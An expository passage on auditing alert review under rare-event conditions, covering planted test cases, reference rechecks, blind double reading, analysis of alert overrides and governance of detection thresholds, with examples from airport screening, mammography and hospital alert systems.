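Rechecking dismissed alerts cannot reveal events the detector never flagged. An auditor can look for those by starting with the highest-scoring unflagged cases. If scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, checking cases within half a standard deviation below the threshold finds missed events about 30 times as fast as random sampling. But some dangers never raise the score, like the pistol at Antioch High School that the cameras did not capture. Organisations usually learn of those from other people, as the Illinois computing centre did with four of the 11 successful attacks against it.

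### Planted test cases

Airports test their screeners with fake threats. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners at many airports under EU rules must retrain and pass an exam if they find too few of these images. Screeners at the airport they studied found 88% of them on average.

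Planted cases make up for the scarcity of real events in an alert queue. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted alerts, the true hit rate is probably between 83% and 94%. A criterion stricter by 0.5 standard deviations would lower the hit rate from 90% to 78%. Detecting that fall would take about 150 planted alerts before the change and 150 after it.

Planted targets may also help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Half the students got 50 extra displays, each with a T and feedback, scattered among 250 ordinary ones. They found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%.

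The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O but the researchers planted only one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because students looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often, but did not inspect more letters before giving up. Planting only guns might therefore do little to help airport screeners find bombs.

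Becker and colleagues conclude that planting improved people's ability to tell targets from other letters, because false alarms did not increase. But it could be hard to rule out that people just became more willing to report a target. A change in willingness large enough to raise the hit rate from 68% to 76% would raise a false-alarm rate of 1% to only about 1.8%.

False alarms did seem to increase in a smaller study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which compared two ways of using the same number of readings. Either two people read every image, with a third settling disagreements, or one person read every image and spent the other half of the readings on planted targets. The planted targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with simulated tumours, people found more targets when some were planted but also raised more false alarms, and d′ was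 about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one. With only 14 first readers in each experiment, they could have missed a modest improvement in d′.

A more liberal criterion can still be useful. Adding about 1,000 planted alerts to the queue of 10,098 would raise the share of real or planted events from 1% to 10% and add 17 hours of review. If a reviewer had become too strict and this lowered their criterion by 0.5, they would confirm about 12 more real events and 340 more harmless cases. That is worthwhile only if a missed event is more than about 29 times as bad as a wrong confirmation.

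Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. They judged that 34% had visible faults or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image because it looked fake, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones.

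A planted alert must also never reach anyone who might act on it. In 1979, a simulated attack reached such people through the American missile warning system. A school that plants gun images would need software that identifies the test as soon as the reviewer answers, before an alert goes to a principal or the police.

### Practice with common targets

Reviewers can also practise outside the live queue, on short sets of cases where real events are common. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people checked 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of them with targets. Ten times during the task, they got a set of 40 practice bags, half with targets, and feedback on their answers. They missed no larger a share of the targets in the ordinary bags than in the practice bags. They also raised more false alarms, so the practice had changed their criterion but not d′. In similar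 studies of airport screeners and of specialists who read cervical smears, practice increased d′ as well.

That experiment increased the number of bags by 40%. Becker and colleagues found that a single practice set of 50 displays among 250 worked about as well as scattered planted targets, with half the extra work. It is unclear how often reviewers would need to repeat the practice. Chen and Howe say the effect wears off within a few dozen cases, but in Wolfe's study of skin lesions it lasted for hours.

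When real events are rare, giving reviewers feedback on ordinary cases could make things worse, because it tends to make them demand more evidence before reporting an event. Weatherford and colleagues advise against using feedback in identity checks for this reason, and point out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which misleading feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report abnormalities. Reviewers would probably stop trusting an employer who did this once they found out.

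Attempts to make people search more carefully have often failed. The failures Becker and colleagues list include making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. One method did eliminate the low-prevalence effect by requiring people to pick the item that most resembled a target, even if there was no target. But this produces a suspect in every harmless case, and the effect came back when other researchers added a second step in which people judged whether the suspect was real.

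### Reference cases

Organisations can detect a moving criterion by giving reviewers the same cases again. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American school pupils, has to make sure that its markers do not become stricter or more lenient from one year to the next. Current markers therefore score some answers from earlier years, and the two sets of scores are compared with a simple test that NAEP's *t statistics* describes:

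t = mean change in score / standard error of that change

If t is above 1.5 or below −1.5, the markers stop until their trainer and supervisor find a way to correct the difference, usually by discussing sample answers or retraining.

Suppose reviewers recheck 200 old alerts. They dismiss 12 that they once confirmed and confirm four that they once dismissed. Counting a confirmation as 1 and a dismissal as 0, the mean change is −0.04 and its standard error is 0.02, so t is about −2 and the team should stop. A manager who looked only at agreement might have been reassured, because the reviewers gave the same answer as before on 92% of the alerts. If eight alerts had changed in each direction, the reviewers would be inconsistent but no stricter than before. Agreement would still be 92%, but t would be zero.

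With large samples, about 15% of NAEP's checks stop markers whose scoring has not changed. A team that checked weekly with the same limit would stop work unnecessarily about eight times a year. That is acceptable if a stop means an hour of discussion, but not if it leaves a hospital with no one to answer alerts.

Having reviewers judge old cases again doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it suits vague categories such as "credible threat". It can show that reviewers have become stricter, but not whether they were right before. The set of old cases should include many borderline ones, because a small change in criterion affects those most, and should be large enough that reviewers don't remember their earlier answers. According to NAEP, its supervisors also reread about 5% of each marker's current work. A team reviewing alerts could do the same to catch problems that its old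 cases no longer represent.

### Blind double review

In blind double review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's decision. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured its effect across 99,013 mammograms. The first readers called back 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers called back another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. Finding each extra cancer required about 1,200 more readings and led to about 6.5 more false alarms.

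The two readers probably tended to miss the same cancers. If the first readers missed a quarter of all cancers, they missed about 205. Second readers with the same hit rate would have found about 154 of those if their mistakes were unrelated to the first readers' mistakes, but they found 82. The earlier calculations for a second alert reviewer assumed unrelated mistakes, so they may be too optimistic.

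Some of the extra detections may also be less valuable than they look. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an English study in which cancers found only by the second reader were smaller and of lower grade. Finding them early might save lives, or it might lead to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that mammogram readers who cannot see a colleague's decision call back more women and find more cancers than those who can. But British systems let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and current European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding. In an alert queue, having a second reviewer read every alert blind would double the 168 hours of work. Doing this for a random tenth of alerts would add about 17 hours and still show which kinds of alert reviewers disagree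 about.

### Reasons for overrides

Override records are easy to analyse but often contain little information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden medication alerts and selected "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. Of the explanations they typed, 68% were nonsense, such as "CCCC". *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using a language model to summarise override comments, which can only help if the comments are meaningful.

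Counting overrides for each alert and then talking to the people involved seems more useful. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, did this at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. They examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert from January to June 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

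A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff reviewed the worst alerts and could often explain the problem quickly. For example, nurses had overridden 98% of 141,431 alerts about suicidal thoughts. These alerts had two faults that a count of overrides could not have revealed. The software raised them because of diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else, and it gave nurses no way to act from within the alert.

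Another alert warned that a patient was not under the right precautions for an infection. Staff began overriding it much more often in April 2023, until it accounted for almost 10% of all overrides. Technical staff found no change in the alert's logic. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, so this was baseline drift. Interviews also showed that bedside nurses, many of them new, thought infection control staff should handle the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to infection control staff instead.

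The study includes no override rates from after the change, so it shows how to find a malfunctioning alert but not how much the correction helped. Its method also starts with the alerts that people override most, so it misses alerts that fail to appear when they should, because nobody can override them.

### Which one has drifted

The confirmation rate, the share of alerts that reviewers confirm, can fall because of a change in the reviewer or in the detector. In the example of a million cases, the reviewer confirms 589 of 10,098 alerts, or 5.8%. If the rate falls to 2.35%, the reviewer's criterion may have become stricter by 0.5, or the detector may have started to flag umbrellas, adding 15,000 alerts that the reviewer correctly dismisses.

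| | Before | Stricter reviewer | Detector flags umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,098 | 10,098 | 25,098 |
| Alerts confirmed | 589 | 237 | 589 |
| Confirmation rate | 5.8% | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Real events dismissed | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| Real reference cases confirmed, of 100 | 90 | 78 | 90 |
| Harmless reference cases confirmed, of 100 | 5 | about 2 | 5 |

A manager who saw only the confirmation rate might decide that the detector was raising too many false alerts and set a stricter threshold. That might be sensible in the umbrella case, but in the case of the stricter reviewer, the detector would miss more events on top of the 12 extra ones the reviewer already dismisses. The team can tell which problem it has from the number of alerts and the scores on reference cases.

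Using both real and harmless reference cases also distinguishes a strict reviewer from a rushed one. If the reviewer had confirmed 78 of the real cases and 12 of the harmless ones, the criterion would hardly have changed, but d′ would have fallen from 2.93 to about 1.95. The likely causes would be lack of time, tiredness or worse images, and practice aimed at the criterion would not help much. This could easily happen after the umbrellas arrive, because reviewers would have two and a half times as many alerts to check.

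When alerts increase, staff can check whether the software has changed by running a fixed set of stored images through it again. If the scores are different, someone has changed the software or its settings. If the scores are the same, the cause is probably in the new cases. More people may be passing the cameras, or they may be carrying different things. Rerunning stored images would not reveal a dirty lens, so staff also need to hold a test object in front of the camera from time to time.

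None of these measures would reliably reveal a new kind of attack that scores low. When an organisation learns of such an attack, it should add the case to its reference set and test both the detector and the reviewers on it.

### Who may change a threshold

At Mayo, a committee approved new alerts, and those who requested an alert reported on its value within three months of launch. But it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for improving it after that. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend that every alert have a permanent owner, and that someone from the staff who use it help monitor it.

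The owner should have the authority to change the threshold, but should not do so alone. Reviewers and vendors should be able to propose a change, and someone responsible for the consequences of misses and false alarms should have to approve it. Reviewers know which alerts are useless, but they also benefit from a shorter queue, and a vendor knows the software but does not face the consequences of a missed event or a police visit. The same rule should apply to exceptions, since each one raises the threshold for some cases.

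Anyone proposing a new threshold should state how many alerts it would remove and how many real events it might lose. For example, tightening the original threshold to the one from the cost rule would save about 7,600 reviews. If a missed event is 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, the change is worthwhile as long as it loses fewer than 7.6 of the 100 real events. Suppose the team tests the new threshold on 30 past events that the old one flagged, and it flags them all. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 10% of such events, so the test is too small. With 40 events and no misses, the limit would be 7.5%, just enough to justify the change if future events resemble past ones.

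Sometimes a team must change its alerts before it can gather evidence for the change, as when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave. The alerts' owner should be able to make such a change immediately, but with an expiry date, so that the old threshold returns unless someone presents evidence for keeping the new one. Without an expiry date, a temporary change can last for years, like the Program Files exclusion in SigmaHQ's ransomware rule.
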